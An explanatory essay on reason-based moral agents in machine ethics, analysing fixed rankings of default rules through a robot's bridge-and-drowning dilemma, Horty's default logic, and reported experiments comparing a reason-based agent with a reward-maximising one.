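# Expected outcomes and fixed rankings of reasons in machine ethics

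## The question and the bridge example

Machine ethics is the study of how to build artificial agents, such as robots or self-driving cars, that treat people acceptably when no human is controlling them. One approach gives the agent a ranked set of moral reasons. When two reasons favour incompatible actions, the agent acts on the higher-ranked one. In its simplest form, the ranking ignores the expected outcomes of the agent's actions. It is an open question whether those outcomes should change the ranking, loosen what counts as having done one's duty, or be kept out of the agent's moral reasoning altogether.

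A small example is central to discussion of the question. A delivery robot has to carry a package from the northern shore of a river to the southern shore, and the only way across is a narrow bridge. People walking in the area sometimes fall into the water, cannot get out alone, and soon drown unless the robot pulls them out. If the robot runs into someone on the bridge, it may push that person in. Suppose someone is drowning and someone else is standing on the bridge, between the robot and the drowning person. The robot can push past at once, or it can wait for the bridge to clear and risk arriving too late.

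Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) introduced this setting in *Acting for the Right Reasons* as a grid world, a map of square fields on which the robot can move one field at a time, stand idle, or pull a person out of a neighbouring water field. They distinguish four situations by their morally relevant facts. If nobody is in trouble or in the way, the robot makes its delivery. If a person is drowning, it should drop the delivery and help, and if a person is crossing the bridge, it should wait. In the hard case, a person is drowning and the bridge is blocked. Baum and colleagues call this a moral dilemma, but only in the weak sense that two moral requirements conflict, and they leave open whether one of the options is right.

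People's views on what the robot should do in the bridge example depend on details that this sorting leaves out. In her master's thesis at Saarland University, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) names several: how likely a collision is to knock the person off the bridge, how badly the fall would harm them, and how likely the robot is to reach the drowning person in time without endangering anyone. The question about expected outcomes, in the form discussed here, also comes from her thesis.

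### Reasons, obligations and expected return

A normative reason is a fact that counts for or against an action. The fact that someone is drowning counts for a rescue, and the fact that someone is standing on the bridge counts against barging across it. Philosophers disagree about what makes a fact a reason. Some say reasons are the facts one ought to consider in deliberation. Others say they are the facts that make an action required or forbidden. A third group says facts are reasons because of some good or valuable end, and a fourth says no informative answer exists. A robot can work with reasons without settling this question, but the third view clearly allows outcomes to help determine which facts are reasons.

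A single reason supports only a pro tanto obligation, one that a stronger reason can override. In the bridge example, the two pro tanto obligations are φ_C, not to push anyone off the bridge, and φ_R, to rescue the person in the water as fast as possible. A reason remains a reason even when it is overridden, and Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, count this as an advantage of reasons over rigid rules. A robot that pushes past someone to save a life still had a reason not to push, and it will act on that reason the next time the bridge is occupied and nobody is in the water.

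The other half of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error. At every step the agent is in some state (here, the positions of the robot and the people), takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The aim of training is to find the policy that collects the most reward over a whole run, with later rewards counting for less. A reward on the nth step is multiplied by γ^(n−1), where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The same action can have different results on different occasions, so the agent can predict this total only as an average, called the expected return.

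Dargasz trained her networks with a discount factor of 0.9. At that rate, if a rescue has a reward of 1, a rescue completed on the fourth step has a return of 0.9³, about 0.73, and one completed on the seventh step has a return of 0.9⁶, about 0.53. If the person drowns before the seventh step in half of all cases, the expected return of the slower rescue falls to about 0.27. The expected return of a rescue therefore depends on both how soon help comes and how likely it is to come at all, so it is not the same as the probability that the rescue succeeds.

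### Three ways to build a moral agent

The most direct way to apply reinforcement learning to ethics is to reward good outcomes and penalise bad ones. Many researchers do this with multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives separate rewards for separate aims, usually combined into one weighted sum. Dargasz's example for the bridge is a reward of +1 when everyone is out of the water and −1 when the robot pushes someone in. She objects that this approach presupposes consequentialism, the view that only consequences make actions right or wrong, and philosophers dispute whether every moral theory can be expressed in consequentialist terms.

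She also objects that choosing the numbers settles the conflict between the two obligations without anyone openly deciding how to settle it. A toy calculation illustrates this (the simplifications are not hers). Suppose that pushing past always ends with both people safely out of the water, that waiting saves the drowning person with probability p, and that there is no discounting. If the penalty for a push is c, pushing yields 1 − c and waiting yields p. With a penalty of 1, the robot never gains by pushing, but with a penalty of 0.5 it pushes whenever p is below 0.5. A designer could choose the threshold for p first and calculate the penalty from it, but with discounting, several people and a delivery reward, the threshold becomes much harder to find, let alone defend.

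Designers can use a fixed set of rules instead of numbers. Emery Neufeld and colleagues have built a "normative supervisor", a program that uses a logic of obligation and permission to check the actions open to a learning agent and remove those the rules forbid. Designers can rank the rules, for instance by putting rescuing above not pushing, so that they know what the agent will do when rules conflict. This approach is deontological, meaning that it judges actions by whether they follow rules rather than by their results. Someone also has to write the rules beforehand. Dargasz adds that such a supervisor treats ethics as a set of constraints, whereas rescuing someone is a task the agent has to take up.

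The reason-based approach keeps an explicit order, but the agent learns both its reasons and their ranking from criticism of particular cases. This is modelled on ordinary human conduct. People who could not name the correct moral theory can still say that they stopped because somebody was drowning, and that this mattered more than their errand. Since the right answer to the bridge dilemma is disputed, Baum and colleagues require only that the robot's action be justifiable. They call an action internally justified if the reasons the agent has favour it overall, and externally justified if the reasons there really are favour it overall. An agent that lacks some of the relevant reasons can meet the internal standard and fail the external one. This could happen to an agent that cannot take into account how much time a drowning person has left, if that time is morally relevant.

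In the dilemma, an agent with a fixed ranking of reasons and an agent with an equivalent ordered rule set would do the same thing. Dargasz acknowledges this similarity and counts it in favour of both, since people directly control the priority in either case. Her agent differs from the rule-based agent in how it acquires its order and in its ability to take up moral tasks. To be neutral between moral theories, an agent must also be able to take in the kinds of reasons that different theories recognise.

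### How the reason-based agent works

Dargasz built an agent that she calls a reason-based artificial moral agent (RBAMA). At each step, the agent first reads the morally relevant facts from the state. The simulated environment supplies these facts as labels, B if someone is on the bridge and D if someone is in the water, so the agent does not have to recognise a drowning person from a camera image.

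A reasoning unit then applies default rules to these facts. A default rule has the form "if fact X holds, do Y" and is defeasible, meaning another rule can override it. The rule δ_C leads from B (a person is on the bridge) to φ_C (the obligation not to push). The rule δ_R leads from D (a person is in the water) to φ_R (the obligation to rescue). The default rules and their ranking make up the agent's reason theory. The formalism comes from the philosopher John Horty, whose logic of reasons defines which rules an agent may act on together.

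Before using the ranking, the reasoning unit checks whether the obligations conflict by comparing the next moves that comply with each. Dargasz treats φ_C as a moral constraint, which usually leaves the agent several permissible moves. She treats φ_R as a moral goal. Because φ_R requires the fastest possible rescue, only one move complies with it in any state, the move selected by the agent's trained rescue policy. Suppose the robot stands directly north of the person on the bridge. The rescue policy selects a step down, into that person. The obligation not to push forbids only that step, so the robot may still step left, right or up, stand idle, or pull someone out of the water. No move complies with both obligations, so the reasoning unit records a conflict.

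This test does not take into account how long the drowning person can hold out. The robot would register the same conflict if it had an hour to spare, because waiting even one step falls short of "as fast as possible". The bridge case is therefore a dilemma for this agent partly because the duty to rescue is worded so strictly. A different account of what fulfils that duty could remove the conflict without changing the ranking.

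When the agent has no ranking for two conflicting rules, it picks one at random. Once it has a fixed ranking, a priority order that is the same in every situation, it follows the same rule every time they conflict. In the experiments, δ_R ranked above δ_C, so the robot pushed past the person on the bridge even when it had time to wait.

The agent's next step depends on the kind of obligation that prevails. If only constraints bind the agent, it continues the delivery, but a filter called the moral shield restricts its moves. The delivery network ranks the available moves, another network estimates which move would push someone off the bridge, and the filter passes on the highest-ranked move that remains. If the obligation to rescue prevails, the rescue network takes control and the delivery is interrupted. Dargasz trained the rescue network by reinforcement learning, with a reward for getting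 everyone out of the water, so the agent already contains estimates of expected return for a rescue. It uses them to choose the next move after δ_R has prevailed, but the reasoning unit never receives them.

The last component, the moral judge, is outside the agent. It can be a person, a group or a program, and it observes what the agent does and steps in when the agent violates an obligation. The judge tells the agent which obligation it should have met and which fact was the reason for it, roughly as a bystander might tell someone that they should have pulled the man out because he was drowning. The agent adds the rule if it lacks it and adjusts the ranking. In the thesis, the judge is a program with a hand-written reason theory, so the experiments do not show how the agent would fare with human critics, who may contradict themselves or each other.

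### Why blindness to outcomes counts as a limitation

All the premises in this reason theory are statements about the present: someone is on the bridge, someone is in the water. None gives the probability of an action's outcomes. Dargasz considers this an advantage because the agent treats like cases alike and its priorities do not reverse at an arbitrary value set by a reward function.

She nevertheless lists it as a limitation, because the appeal of reasons was that they do not commit the designer to a moral theory. Many people have the consequentialist intuition that the likely results of an action bear on whether one ought to do it, and a framework meant to be open to different moral views should be able to accommodate that intuition. The moral judge should decide whether outcomes count, but this is already settled if the agent can only process present facts under a fixed ranking.

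The format of the feedback shows how tight the restriction is, because a judge has to cite one of the current labels as the reason. Suppose an agent without any ranking has just pushed someone off the bridge, and the judge thinks it should have waited because there was plenty of time. No label stands for that reason. The nearest available criticism is that the agent should not have pushed because someone was on the bridge. From this the agent would learn to rank δ_C above δ_R in every later conflict, including those in which someone will die if it waits.

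This argument supports letting the agent consider expected outcomes, but it does not establish that the agent should. Someone who holds that the chances of success must never affect the priority of a rescue can accept the argument and still instruct the agent to ignore them. Dargasz insists that leaving expected outcomes out must remain possible, since an agent that had to consider them would not be neutral either.

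She sketches two ways to take expected outcomes into account. One is a fulfilment threshold, τ, which relaxes the obligation to rescue without changing the ranking. Any action whose expected return for the rescue exceeds τ counts as fulfilling that obligation. If waiting a step still keeps the expected return above τ, the robot can wait and meet both obligations, so it no longer detects a conflict.

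The reordering rule is a default rule whose conclusion ranks one of two other default rules above the other. It keeps the duty strict and makes the ranking depend on the situation. If some action that pushes nobody still has a high enough expected return for the rescue, δ_C outranks δ_R. Otherwise, δ_R outranks δ_C.

Dargasz's thesis describes both devices as future work. She implemented neither, and her experiments test only the fixed ranking. The earlier paper by Baum and colleagues set out the formal framework and postponed its evaluation. Jahn and colleagues extend the approach to other kinds of agent in an architecture called GRACE. They refer to two proof-of-concept implementations, but they illustrate their own design with invented cases about an AI therapist and also postpone systematic evaluation. Any claim about how a robot with a fulfilment threshold or a reordering rule would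 behave on the bridge is therefore a deduction from Dargasz's definitions.

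## How a fixed ranking of reasons settles a conflict

The agent's reasoning unit uses a list of present facts and a ranked set of default rules to decide what the agent must do. Baum and colleagues take the procedure from John Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* (2012), as does Dargasz. Horty calls the facts, the rules and the ranking together a default theory. It is a fixed priority default theory if the ranking is the same in every situation. In his variable priority theories, reasons determine the ranking, so it can change from case to case.

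### The default theory

A fixed priority default theory, written ⟨W, 𝒟, <⟩, has three parts. W is the background information, a set of statements that the agent takes to be true. 𝒟 is the set of default rules (the script letter distinguishes it from D, the label for a drowning person). The symbol < is the ranking, and δ < δ′ means that δ′ has priority over δ. The ranking is a strict partial order, which means that no rule ranks above itself, and a rule that ranks above a second rule also ranks above every rule below the second. Some pairs of rules may be unranked relative to each other.

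The bridge agent has the rules δ_C = B → φ_C and δ_R = D → φ_R, with δ_C < δ_R. The part before the arrow is the premise, Prem(δ), and the part after it is the conclusion, Conc(δ). In the 2024 paper, φ_C was an obligation to wait in front of the bridge. Dargasz later changed it to an obligation not to push anyone off, but the logic works the same way for both versions.

A scenario S is any subset of 𝒟, so it is a candidate set of rules for the agent to act on. Two rules give four candidates: neither rule, δ_C alone, δ_R alone, or both. Horty's definitions determine which candidates are acceptable. In the formulas, ⊢ means "logically entails" and ¬ means "not".

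- A rule is triggered in S if the background information and the conclusions of the rules in S together entail its premise: Triggered(S) = {δ ∈ 𝒟 : W ∪ Conc(S) ⊢ Prem(δ)}.
- A rule is conflicted in S if the same information entails the opposite of its conclusion: Conflicted(S) = {δ ∈ 𝒟 : W ∪ Conc(S) ⊢ ¬Conc(δ)}.
- A rule is defeated in S if a triggered rule of higher rank has a conclusion that rules out its own: Defeated(S) = {δ ∈ 𝒟 : some δ′ ∈ Triggered(S) has δ < δ′ and W ∪ {Conc(δ′)} ⊢ ¬Conc(δ)}.
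- A rule is binding in S if it is triggered, not conflicted and not defeated.

A scenario S is proper if S = Binding(S). An agent that adopts a proper scenario has no grounds for dropping any of the scenario's rules or adding another.

A defeating rule has to be triggered, but it does not have to belong to S, the set of rules the agent is considering. If it did, an agent could keep a weak rule in force simply by leaving the stronger one out of S. This part of the definition of defeat matters for the bridge.

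### Four inputs from the bridge

Suppose first that someone is on the bridge and nobody is in the water, so that W = {B}. For all four candidates S, B triggers δ_C and nothing triggers δ_R. Binding(S) is therefore always {δ_C}. Only the candidate {δ_C} equals its own binding set, so the robot must not push. By the same steps, W = {D} gives {δ_R}, and the robot must go to the rescue.

If B and D both hold, the obligations may still be compatible, for example when the person on the bridge is standing well away from the fastest route to the person in the water. Here W = {B, D}, and both rules are triggered. δ_R ranks higher, but its conclusion does not contradict that of δ_C, so it does not defeat δ_C. The only proper scenario is {δ_C, δ_R}. The ranking therefore has no effect, and both reasons bind the robot equally.

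In the hard case the person on the bridge is in the way. The agent adds a statement that it cannot meet both obligations, which gives W = {B, D, ¬(φ_C ∧ φ_R)}. Both rules are triggered in every candidate, and the other definitions give these results:

| Candidate S | Conflicted | Defeated | Binding(S) | Proper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither rule | none | δ_C | {δ_R} | no |
| {δ_C} | δ_R | δ_C | none | no |
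| {δ_R} | δ_C | δ_C | {δ_R} | yes |
| {δ_C, δ_R} | both | δ_C | none | no |

Adopting only δ_C is consistent, but δ_R is also triggered, ranks higher and rules out φ_C, so it defeats δ_C. Adopting both rules contradicts the agent's background information. Adopting neither leaves out δ_R, which nothing defeats. The only remaining option is {δ_R}, so the robot must rescue even though this means pushing past.

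### How the agent detects a conflict

Whether two obligations conflict depends on where everyone is standing, so at every step the agent has to work out whether ¬(φ_C ∧ φ_R) holds. That statement is not part of its learned reason theory.

Baum and colleagues identify an obligation φ with the set of action sequences that would fulfil it from the current state s. The agent collects the first action of each sequence in a set, T₁^φ(s). If an action is missing from this set, taking it now would breach the obligation. A group of rules 𝒟′ conflicts in s if all its premises are among the current labels, l(s), and no single action appears in all the sets that belong to its conclusions:

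Prem(𝒟′) ⊆ l(s) and ⋂_{δ ∈ 𝒟′} T₁^{Conc(δ)}(s) = ∅.

When the robot stands directly north of the person on the bridge, the sets for φ_C and φ_R share no action, so the agent adds ¬(φ_C ∧ φ_R) to W. The 2024 paper assumes that the designers supply these sets for every obligation and every state, and leaves the question of how an agent could learn them to later research.

Because the test covers only the next action, the robot can recognise a conflict late. Suppose it is two fields north of the person on the bridge. A step down brings it closer to the rescue and touches nobody, so the two obligations are compatible and both rules bind. One step later, the person is directly in front of the robot, so the obligations are incompatible and δ_C no longer binds. A test that compared whole sequences of actions could detect the conflict earlier.

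### When the ranking is silent

Now take the hard case without any order between δ_C and δ_R. No rule can be defeated, so {δ_C} and {δ_R} are both proper scenarios. Horty offers two readings of such a result. On the conflict reading, the agent ought to do whatever at least one proper scenario supports, so it ought to rescue and also ought not to push, and it will fail in one of the two. On the disjunctive reading, the agent ought to do only what every proper scenario supports, and all that these two have in common is "rescue or do not push". Baum and colleagues choose the disjunctive reading. (Their formal definition assigns "each" and "any" the other way round, but the disjunction that they derive requires the version given here.)

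Dargasz defends the agent's random choice between the two scenarios as a way to avoid paralysis, and compares an agent that cannot choose to Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two equally tempting piles of hay.

When the ranking does not order the conflicting reasons, the published algorithm chooses at random, and it draws again at every step. The robot can still push after deciding to wait, but it cannot undo a push. If both scenarios are equally likely and nobody moves, the chance that the robot is still waiting after n draws is (1/2)ⁿ, or one in eight after three. Random choice therefore favors pushing, and leads to a push in most conflicts that last several steps.

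Jahn and colleagues handle open conflicts differently in GRACE. In one of their invented cases, a patient tells an AI therapist that he is about to hurt himself and asks it not to intervene. The rule about reporting a foreseeable risk and the rule about following the patient's wishes are not ranked against each other. The moral module passes both options to the module that chooses actions, which may then estimate how real the danger is and how likely an intervention is to succeed. Expected outcomes can therefore influence what the agent does, but only where the ranking doesn't settle the conflict.

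### What an inspectable order offers

Under a fixed ranking, the agent's binding obligations follow from a short list of facts, a record of which obligations are incompatible, and an order that anyone can read. Situations that match on all three always receive the same verdict. For the bridge, an auditor can check every possible input by hand, as above. Someone who thinks the robot should have waited can point to δ_C < δ_R as the exact item they dispute and ask to have it removed or reversed.

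Checking gets harder as the theory grows, because the procedure that Baum and colleagues describe tests every subset of the rules to see whether it is proper. There are four subsets for two rules and more than a million for twenty.

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) give a philosophical argument for this kind of design in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*. Metanormative theory studies the concepts that moral and other norms share, such as reasons, rightness and value. Philosophers in the field distinguish overall assessments, such as that an act is required, from the considerations that contribute to them, such as reasons. Knoks and Slavkovik welcome designs that let us explain an agent's overall duties in terms of these contributing considerations. The bridge agent's duty can be explained this way. It had to rescue because someone was drowning, and that reason had priority over the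 reason not to push.

They add that such an explanation is largely independent of deeper moral theory. A utilitarian may hold that drowning is a reason to help because death is a bad consequence, and a Kantian may hold that it is a reason because ignoring the victim fails to respect their dignity. Both can accept the explanation of the robot's action. Because of this independence, the explanation does not show why δ_R should rank above δ_C. The bridge agent has that priority because a judge taught it, and a critic who rejects the priority needs an argument from outside the explanation.

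Machine ethics has made little use of this part of philosophy. The exceptions Knoks and Slavkovik cite are built on normative reasons. They include Horty's research with Ilaria Canavotto on acquiring normative knowledge piece by piece, which inspired the bridge agent's feedback procedure, and Federico Faroldi's *Reasons-Based Artificial Agents* (2026).

### Degrees and probabilities

According to Knoks and Slavkovik, philosophers almost universally agree that reasons come in degrees. An act is either right or wrong, but one reason can favour an act more strongly than another reason favours an alternative. A fixed ranking shows which of two reasons is stronger, but not by how much, or that the same kind of reason is stronger on some occasions than on others. For example, the label B is the same whether a fall from the bridge would mean wet clothes or a broken neck, and the label D is the same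 whether one person or three people are in the water.

Probabilities are lost in the same way, because a statement is either in W or not. If the robot's camera data indicate a 60% probability that someone is drowning, the designer has to decide whether that is enough to add D. Once D is in W, δ_R has its full rank, as if the drowning were certain. Moral philosophers separately dispute what strict priorities imply when a duty only probably applies.

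A designer could put a probability into a premise, for example "a push is more likely than not to knock the person off". The logic can process this like any other statement. But a risk of 51% would then count the same as a risk of 99%, while a risk of 49% would not count at all. More premises with narrower bands would reduce the problem, but the designer would have more rules to write, rank and check.

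These losses do not show that using numbers would be better. Knoks and Slavkovik also consider treating an agent's reward as the strength of a reason, and they find two difficulties. A single reward gives each act only one reason for or against it, when there are usually several. Broken promises and physical harms are also different kinds of thing, so a reason should be more than a number that one can always add to another.

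### Reasons that combine

Another limit is that the definition of defeat only compares one rule with one other rule. Suppose the robot has promised a delivery by noon, and on the way three people ask it for small favours. Any one favour would be too minor to justify breaking the promise, but all three together would justify it. Weights can easily represent this. If the promise has a weight of 5 and each favour a weight of 2, the three favours have a combined weight of 6, which is enough to outweigh the promise, although a single favour is not.

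No ranking of the promise against the individual favours gives this pattern. If the promise ranks above each favour, it defeats them all, however many there are. If a favour ranks above the promise, that favour alone is enough to stop the delivery. The designer can add a compound rule, "if all three people ask, stop and help", and rank it above the promise. GRACE permits premises of this form. But if ten people might ask and any three requests should be enough, the designer needs 120 compound rules, one for each group of three.

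Under Horty's one-against-one definition, the ranking has an effect only when one obligation by itself rules out another. Suppose a child and two adults are drowning, the robot can save any two of them, and the ranking puts the child above both adults. W then contains the statement that the robot cannot save all three. No single rescue rules out any other single rescue, so no rule defeats another. There are three proper scenarios, each consisting of two rescues. If the agent picks one at random, it leaves the child behind in one case out of three, although the child's rescue ranks highest.

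Adding up the weights of reasons would fix both cases but create problems in others. Two bystanders who shout that the same man is drowning do not give the robot twice as much reason to save him. In *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, Keeling argues against the view that one ought to do something exactly when the summed weight of the reasons for it exceeds the summed weight of the reasons against. His dilemma relies on cases in which either of two factors is enough to create an obligation and cases in which both are needed. *The logic of reasons* (2018), a handbook chapter by Shyam Nair and Horty, lists several topics for further research, including whether the strengths of several reasons can combine, where priorities come from, and what structure they have. So Horty does not treat the fixed order as a finished account of how reasons compete.

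### Ross and Dancy against general rankings

The philosopher W. D. Ross accepted that reasons compete but rejected a fixed ranking of them. In *The Right and the Good* (1930) he listed several basic duties, among them keeping promises, making amends, helping others and not harming them. He called these prima facie duties, and they work like the pro tanto obligations of the bridge agent. He thought that no general rule settles which of two conflicting duties is more stringent, so one has to judge the particular case.

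In one of Ross's examples, keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would produce 1,001 units for somebody else. Ross denied that the extra unit justifies breaking the promise, but he allowed that a much larger difference would. A fixed ranking can't match both judgments, because it gives the wrong answer for huge differences if it puts promises first and for tiny differences if it puts benefits first.

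Ross thought the duty not to harm is generally more stringent than the duty to help. This is a reason against the order δ_C < δ_R in the bridge agent, though perhaps a weak one, since the robot may be able to pull out the person it has pushed in.

Jonathan Dancy argued in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) that a fact can be a reason in one context, no reason in another, and a reason for the opposite in a third. Ross, by contrast, thought that a promise always counts in favour of keeping it, even when other duties outweigh it. Dancy also argued that other facts can strengthen or weaken a reason without being reasons themselves. For example, someone's need for help is a stronger reason for me to act if nobody else is around. In the bridge case, D would then be a weaker reason for the robot to hurry if a lifeguard were already swimming towards the victim. If the bridge were on fire, a person's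 presence on it might be a reason to knock them into the water.

Knoks and Slavkovik agree with this tradition when they discuss a reinforcement-learning design by Manel Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues. The agent in that design has a separate reward for each of several values and maximises these rewards in a strict order, starting with the highest value. Knoks and Slavkovik like the separate rewards because they allow for different kinds of moral reason, but they object that the strict order fixes the relative importance of the values across all situations. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a dinner date, but the standard view in philosophy is that a promise can outweigh a person's welfare in other situations. They are criticising an order among rewards, but a fixed ranking of default rules also fixes the relative importance of any two rules that it orders.

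Jahn and colleagues give the most promising defense of rankings. They argue that what counts as a reason usually stays the same across contexts, and that a new setting adds defeaters, which are further reasons that override the old ones there. For the burning bridge, the designer would add a rule that fire is a reason to get the person off the bridge, and rank it above δ_C. Dancy would say that the reason not to push has disappeared or now counts in favor of pushing, while the ranked theory treats it as overridden, but the robot does the same thing on both accounts.

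A defender can also distinguish what morality is from how a machine should decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* makes a similar distinction between how reasons weigh against each other in morality and how an agent should weigh them when deliberating. Even if Ross and Dancy are right about morality, a delivery robot with a few rules might do better with a crude ranking that people can check than with case-by-case judgement that they can't.

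The reply works well for differences that can be stated as a new fact, such as a fire or a lifeguard. It works less well for Ross's promise, where the verdict changes with an amount. The bridge dilemma looks more like the promise, because the factors that seem to matter, such as the time left and the danger of a push, vary continuously.

The mismatch would also affect what the agent learns. The update procedure that Baum and colleagues published ranks the rule a judge cites above the rules the agent acted on, and it never removes an earlier priority. Suppose the judge, like Ross, decides each case on its details. If the robot waits while someone is about to go under, the judge objects that it should have rescued them because they were drowning, and the agent adds δ_C < δ_R. If the robot later pushes although there are minutes to spare, the judge cites the person on the bridge, and the agent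 adds δ_R < δ_C while keeping the first priority.

By Horty's definitions, each rule then defeats the other whenever the two conflict. The only proper scenario is the empty one, so the robot would treat the dilemma as involving no moral obligations and continue its delivery. More criticism of the same kind could not fix this, because the procedure ranks the cited rule above the rules the agent acted on, and the agent acted on none. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that people may give inconsistent feedback and leave that problem to future work, but this judge is consistent, because the two cases differ in how much time was left.

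## What the fixed ranking did in the bridge experiments

The judge in Dargasz's experiments was a program that always put the rescue first. This avoided the trouble that the published update procedure would have with a judge who decides each case on its details. Dargasz used the program's feedback to train a reason-based agent, and compared that agent's behavior on the bridge with that of an agent that learns from rewards alone.

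The main comparison used a seven-by-seven grid with a single bridge. One person crosses the bridge while another walks along the southern shore to a dangerous spot and falls into the water. Anyone in the water drowns after 15 steps, and any collision on the bridge knocks the other person off. Only the starting positions vary. The agents can see where everybody is, but not how many steps a person in the water has left.

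Dargasz trained the rescue network and the delivery network for 3,000 episodes each. An episode is one run of the simulation, of at most 100 steps. Dargasz trained the network that guards against pushes on 30,000 random positions. The judge then criticised the agent over 100 episodes. After that, the agent had both default rules and the order δ_C < δ_R.

In 1,000 test episodes, the agent delivered its package every time. Someone was in the water in 631 episodes, and the agent carried out the rescue in all of them. It detected a conflict between its obligations in 44 episodes and pushed someone off the bridge in exactly those 44. On this map, the ranking therefore led the agent to knock 44 people into dangerous water, but it pulled them all out and none drowned.

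Pushes also matched conflicts on two other maps, with 17 pushes in 17 conflicts on one and 40 in 40 on the other. These matches show that the program works as designed, since δ_R prevails in every conflict, but they are not evidence that the ranking is good.

### The ethical weight

For the comparison agent, Dargasz used a method by Manel Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues. It separates the reward for the agent's ordinary task from a moral reward, which consists of penalties for violating requirements and bonuses for praiseworthy acts. A policy is "ethically optimal" if no other policy has a higher expected moral return. To train a single agent on both rewards, the method adds them together after multiplying the moral reward by an ethical weight, w:

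R = R_delivery + w · (R_push + R_rescue).

The algorithm searches for the smallest w for which every policy with the highest expected total is also ethically optimal. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can then train the agent on the sum.

In the bridge version, a delivery scores 1, a push scores −1, and getting everyone out of the water scores 1. The algorithm returned a weight of 0.53 for episodes that begin at the usual starting position. To cover every state on the map, the weight had to be 3.56. The state that requires the highest weight is one in which the robot is about to deliver the package and has to turn back for a rescue.

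A simplified calculation shows why that state needs such a high weight. Suppose the robot could deliver on its next step, which would end the episode with a return of 1. If it turns back instead, it completes the rescue on the 13th step and the delivery on the 26th. With a discount factor of 0.9, turning back has a return of 0.9¹² · w + 0.9²⁵, or about 0.28w + 0.07. This exceeds 1 only if w is above about 3.3. (The distances are invented, but the result is close to the published weight.)

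Dargasz trained the agent with a weight of 3.45, slightly below 3.56, so strictly speaking the method's guarantee does not cover the most demanding states. Dargasz does not explain the difference.

The weight gives moral duties priority over the delivery, and the reason-based agent has the same priority built in. On another map, someone was stuck in the water but in no danger of drowning, and a slightly longer route to them would have let the robot deliver its package on the way. Both agents took the shorter route, though Dargasz thinks the detour might well have been morally acceptable.

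The weight does not affect the conflict between the two duties, because it multiplies the penalty for pushing and the reward for rescuing by the same number. The designer fixes their relative values, here −1 and +1, before the algorithm starts.

### Forty-four pushes against none

After 30,000 training episodes, the reward-maximising agent also delivered its package in all 1,000 test episodes. Someone was in the water in 874 of them, and the agent carried out 874 rescues and pushed nobody.

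Each agent carried out a rescue in every episode that called for one, although the reason-based agent performed significantly fewer rescues in total, as Dargasz writes. The totals differ because the reward-maximising agent had learned where the person on the shore would fall in, so it went there first and waited for the fall. The reason-based agent carried on with its delivery and often finished before anyone was in the water. Rescues are counted only when someone falls in, so an agent that kept everyone out of the water would have scored zero. The reward-maximising agent's 243 extra rescues therefore do not mean that it left fewer people to drown during the test.

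The useful comparison is therefore between 44 pushes by the fixed-ranking agent and none by the reward-maximising agent. In the dilemma, the reward-maximising agent waited a step for the person on the bridge to move on and still reached the drowning person in time. All 44 pushes may have been avoidable in the same way, but Dargasz does not report how much time was left in each case. She also does not report how often the reward-maximising agent faced the dilemma, so its count of zero is hard to compare with the 44.

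Dargasz gives one set of test results for each trained agent and mentions no repeated training runs. A thousand test episodes measure one agent fairly precisely, but they do not show how much a second agent with the same training would differ. This matters little for the 44 pushes, which follow from the design, but more for the other agent, whose behaviour depends entirely on what its network learned. It is somewhat reassuring that neither of the new reward-maximising agents she trained on two further maps pushed anyone on the map it was trained on.

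### Did the reward-maximising agent overfit?

Dargasz argues that the agent with no pushes overfitted, learning peculiarities of its training environment that would not hold elsewhere. She therefore does not conclude that it is the better moral agent. On this map there is always time to let someone cross the bridge, and the agent could discover this over thousands of episodes without seeing the drowning timer. The moral judge is assumed not to know how long people stay afloat or how likely a collision is to knock someone off, so Dargasz considers it sound to put the rescue first. She adds that a ranking taught by such a judge cannot depend on the timing of one simulated river.

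The agent's habit of waiting at the dangerous spot supports the criticism. It had clearly learned where people fall in on this map and would wait in the wrong place if they fell in elsewhere.

The robot's waiting on the bridge is weaker evidence, because the rewards alone can explain it. As in the earlier toy calculation, the robot never gains by pushing if the penalty is 1, and discounting the later rescue makes a push a net loss even when it is the only way to save the drowning person. An agent with these rewards should wait whether or not there is time. In the dilemma, the rewards work like a fixed ranking with δ_C on top, so the contrast between 44 pushes and none may reflect opposite priorities more than a difference between ignoring and considering outcomes.

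Testing the agent on a map where waiting always comes too late would separate the two explanations, but Dargasz reports no such test. If the agent still waited, the size of the penalty would explain why. If it pushed, it would have learned something about time, and the calculation above would be incomplete.

The judge's ignorance is also a weaker defence of the ranking than it seems. Suppose a judge doesn't know how long the person can stay afloat and considers every limit from 1 to 15 steps equally likely. Waiting one step then determines whether the person survives in at most one case out of 15, while pushing past certainly endangers the person on the bridge if collisions always knock people off. The judge could still reasonably put the rescue first, but would need a further reason, such as the view that no avoidable risk to a drowning person is acceptable.

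### What happened on changed maps

Some of the experiments tested how well the agents' behaviour carried over to new conditions. Dargasz trained both agents on a map with two bridges and a dangerous spot on the southern shore, then moved the spot to one of the bridges. Without retraining, the reason-based agent earned only 99 rescue rewards across the 396 episodes in which someone was in the water, because its rescue network kept steering it towards the old spot. The reward-maximising agent did worse, earning 61 across 791 episodes.

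In another test, a person stood on one of the two bridges throughout training, and Dargasz then moved them to the other bridge. The reason-based agent pushed people off in 438 of 1,000 cases. Its guarding network had not been trained with anyone standing on that bridge and no longer detected the danger. The reward-maximising agent pushed people off 195 times and completed only 477 deliveries.

These results are compatible with Dargasz's claim that the agent's ranking is safe from overfitting. She also claims that the design prevents overfitting to when, where and how obligations arise on a particular map, because the agent starts a rescue only once someone is in the water. The results only partly support this. The agent did not start too early on any map, but when the dangerous spot moved, it headed for the wrong place. The ranking also depends on networks that estimate which moves lead to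 a rescue and which lead to a push, and those networks overfitted badly. If the guarding network misses a danger, the agent won't detect a conflict and so won't use its ranking.

The reason-based agent was easier to repair. When the dangerous spot moved, the reason-based agent needed only a new rescue network, while the reward-maximising agent needed a new ethical weight and full retraining. When the bridge was blocked, the reason-based agent needed two new networks, one to recognise the danger and one to find the other route. The ethical weight also became hard to calculate on larger maps. On a map of nine by nine fields with three bridges and four moving people, the calculation exceeded its two-hour limit.

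### When drowning becomes a matter of chance

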